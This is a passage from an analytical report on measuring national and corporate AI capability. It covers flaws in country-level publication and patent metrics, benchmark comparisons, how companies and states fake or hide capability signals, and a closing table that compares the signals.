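| Organisational capacity | Organisations that publish plus organisations that patent | 5,543 | 4,726 |

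The United States ranks first of nine countries on three metrics, and Schmid thinks this makes a strong case that it led the field.

The network result is doubtful, however. The number of possible collaborations should depend on how many organisations each country has, but all nine published densities fit a single denominator of about 630 million. If they share one denominator, the metric only ranks countries by their number of collaborations. Calculating it from each country's own publishing organisations would move the United States from first to last, at about 1.2%, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of organisations. A ranking that depends this much on the denominator is weak support for either conclusion.

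Schmid avoids a composite because earlier research found that the choice of weights can change the ranking a great deal. His own results show how. If an index averaged the countries' ranks, left out network density and gave patents more than half the weight, China would come first. With equal weights on all four, the United States would. (The creators of the Global AI Index, which uses over 100 metrics, report that their ranking stays stable under different weights.)

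He also warns that the metrics are not independent, since a country with more research organisations will probably produce more patents. The method works poorly in secretive fields and ignores technology that a country buys or steals.

The *Country Activity Tracker* from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory similarly reports research publications, patents and private investment separately, without an overall score. Its investment figures exclude listed companies such as Google, Microsoft and Alibaba, and its publication sources miss many papers in Chinese. It also assigns each patent to the office where the owner first filed it, and the observatory's *Country AI Activity Metrics* notes that about half of US applications come from abroad.

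The tracker would have been a poor guide to DeepSeek. High-Flyer funded DeepSeek, so there was no outside investment to record, and DeepSeek had few patents. A companion dataset on individual companies, the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Private-Sector AI Indicators*, was also slow. It calculated patent growth from data typically three to six years old, and the observatory stopped updating it in May 2026.

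Recorded Future's monthly scores allow a rough check of these metrics against real models. The best American model led the best Chinese one in all 15 months from January 2024 to March 2025. That fits Schmid's publication counts and contradicts his patent counts, in which China had almost three times the American total even after the quality adjustment. But a comparison of two countries can't validate a metric, because any measure that put the United States first would have passed, even one unrelated to AI.

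The scores also show the size of the gap, which the national metrics do not. On Arena's scale, a lead of d points means that voters should prefer the stronger model with probability 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)). The American lead fell from 125 points in January 2024, which implies a 67% preference, to 24 points when R1 appeared, which implies 53%. A ranking would have shown the United States first and China second throughout.

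### Faking signals and hiding them

Faking makes a signal less informative even when most examples are genuine. Suppose a signal appears at 60% of companies with a breakthrough and 20% of those without. If a quarter of the companies with neither a breakthrough nor the signal fake it, the 20% rises to 40% and the likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 1.5. If half of them fake it, both figures are 60% and the signal provides no evidence either way.

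Concealment lowers the other figure, the probability that the signal appears when there has been a breakthrough. If half the companies whose breakthroughs would have produced the signal suppress it, it appears in only 30% of cases with a breakthrough. Its absence then lowers the probability of a breakthrough from 10% to about 9%, compared with about 5% if there were no concealment.

Patent counts are easy to inflate when somebody rewards them, as China's filing subsidies did. Schmid reports that payments for publishing research similarly led to a glut of weak papers there. Cloutier and colleagues note that developers can also raise their scores on public benchmarks by training models on close imitations of the tasks. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' own composite score, but they still preferred Fable for daily work.

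A company can also stage a leak. In 2010 John Martellaro, a former marketing manager at Apple, described how executives there would ask a colleague to phone a trusted journalist, rather than email, and casually mention a piece of information. This let the company test the reaction to a price or unsettle a competitor without announcing anything. An AI developer could do the same with a rumour about an unreleased model, and an analyst would find it hard to tell the planted rumour from an unauthorised leak.

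Companies have a particular reason to seek attention before selling shares. The accounting researchers Mark Lang and Russell Lundholm found in 2000 that listed companies greatly increased their voluntary disclosures in the six months before a share sale. Among the companies that increased disclosure most, share prices rose before the sale was announced and fell sharply at the announcement, which suggests that some had been using disclosure to raise the price. Within days of releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot was reportedly seeking a stock-market listing at a valuation of about $30 billion. That motive may help explain the release's timing and publicity, but it doesn't cast doubt on the model's quality, because K3 did well in independent tests.

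States have more ways to hide their activity. In June 1943 American censors asked newspapers not to mention uranium, and added several unrelated elements to the request so that it would not reveal which one mattered. Hiding from satellites is harder but possible. In 1995 American officials showed India photographs of its preparations for a nuclear test, which taught the Indians what to conceal. In 1998 India worked largely at night and tested without warning. A government that knows how analysts identify data centres could spread its chips across several ordinary-looking buildings, though it would still have to get rid of the heat they produce.

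DeepSeek may have had a reason to understate its computing power, since American export controls restricted the chips it could buy. In November 2024 ChinaTalk contrasted the 10,000 A100s that the company acknowledged with one analyst's guess of 50,000 newer Nvidia chips. Governments sometimes exaggerate their capabilities. Americans believed in the late 1950s that they were behind in missiles, partly because of Soviet boasts, until satellite photographs in the early 1960s showed otherwise.

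A signal is hard to fake when it costs much more to produce without the capability than with it. A high total cost is not enough, because a data centre, for example, costs billions of dollars whether or not its owner knows how to train a good model. Building one therefore shows wealth and intent, but not capability. A patent filed in several countries is somewhat better evidence than one filed in a single country, because the extra fees discourage worthless filings.

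Repeated payments from many unconnected customers are better evidence, since a company without a useful product would have to pay them to stay. The most convincing signals are results that outsiders can check. Anyone can test an open-weight model, and a computer can check a mathematical proof. A developer can't fake these results, although it can still hide how much human help or computing went into them. These signals also require the developer to reveal something, so they don't help in assessing one that stays silent.

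### The signals side by side

The lags in this table are typical values, and individual cases vary widely.

| Signal | Lag behind the capability | Coverage | Main false alarm | Ease of manipulation | Whether or where |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent counts | About 22 months | Poor for most frontier developers | A filing campaign or a change of vocabulary | Easy | Where, weakly |
| Patent citations | Six years or more | Fields with many patents | Extrapolation to very fast fields | Moderate | Neither; long-run pace of a field |
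| A halt in publication | Can come years before | Groups that used to publish | Censorship or a new company policy | Easy | Whether someone is trying |
| Releases and leaks | One month to a year | Developers that plan to sell | A rival's launch or a minor variant | Easy for leaks, hard for open weights | Both, once outsiders can test the model |
| Job advertisements | Often months before | Openly advertised posts | New funding or a departure | Easy | Where, weakly |
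| Data-centre construction | Months or years before | About half of world AI computing | Fear of falling behind | Hard | Where it could happen |
| Revenue | Months | Developers that sell widely | A shift in market share | Hard if audited | Where |
| Jobs and productivity | Years | The whole economy | Interest rates or the business cycle | Hard | Whether people are using it |
| Share and bond prices | Before release to weeks after | What investors know and can trade on | A change of mood | Hard in large markets | Whether expectations have changed |
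| Cyber operations | Six to 18 months | Operations that someone detects and reports | Ordinary tools or a test that went wrong | Moderate | Whether; weak on where |
| Government decisions | Days to years | What officials know and act on | Politics or a mistake | Easy for the government | Where, if the decision names a developer |
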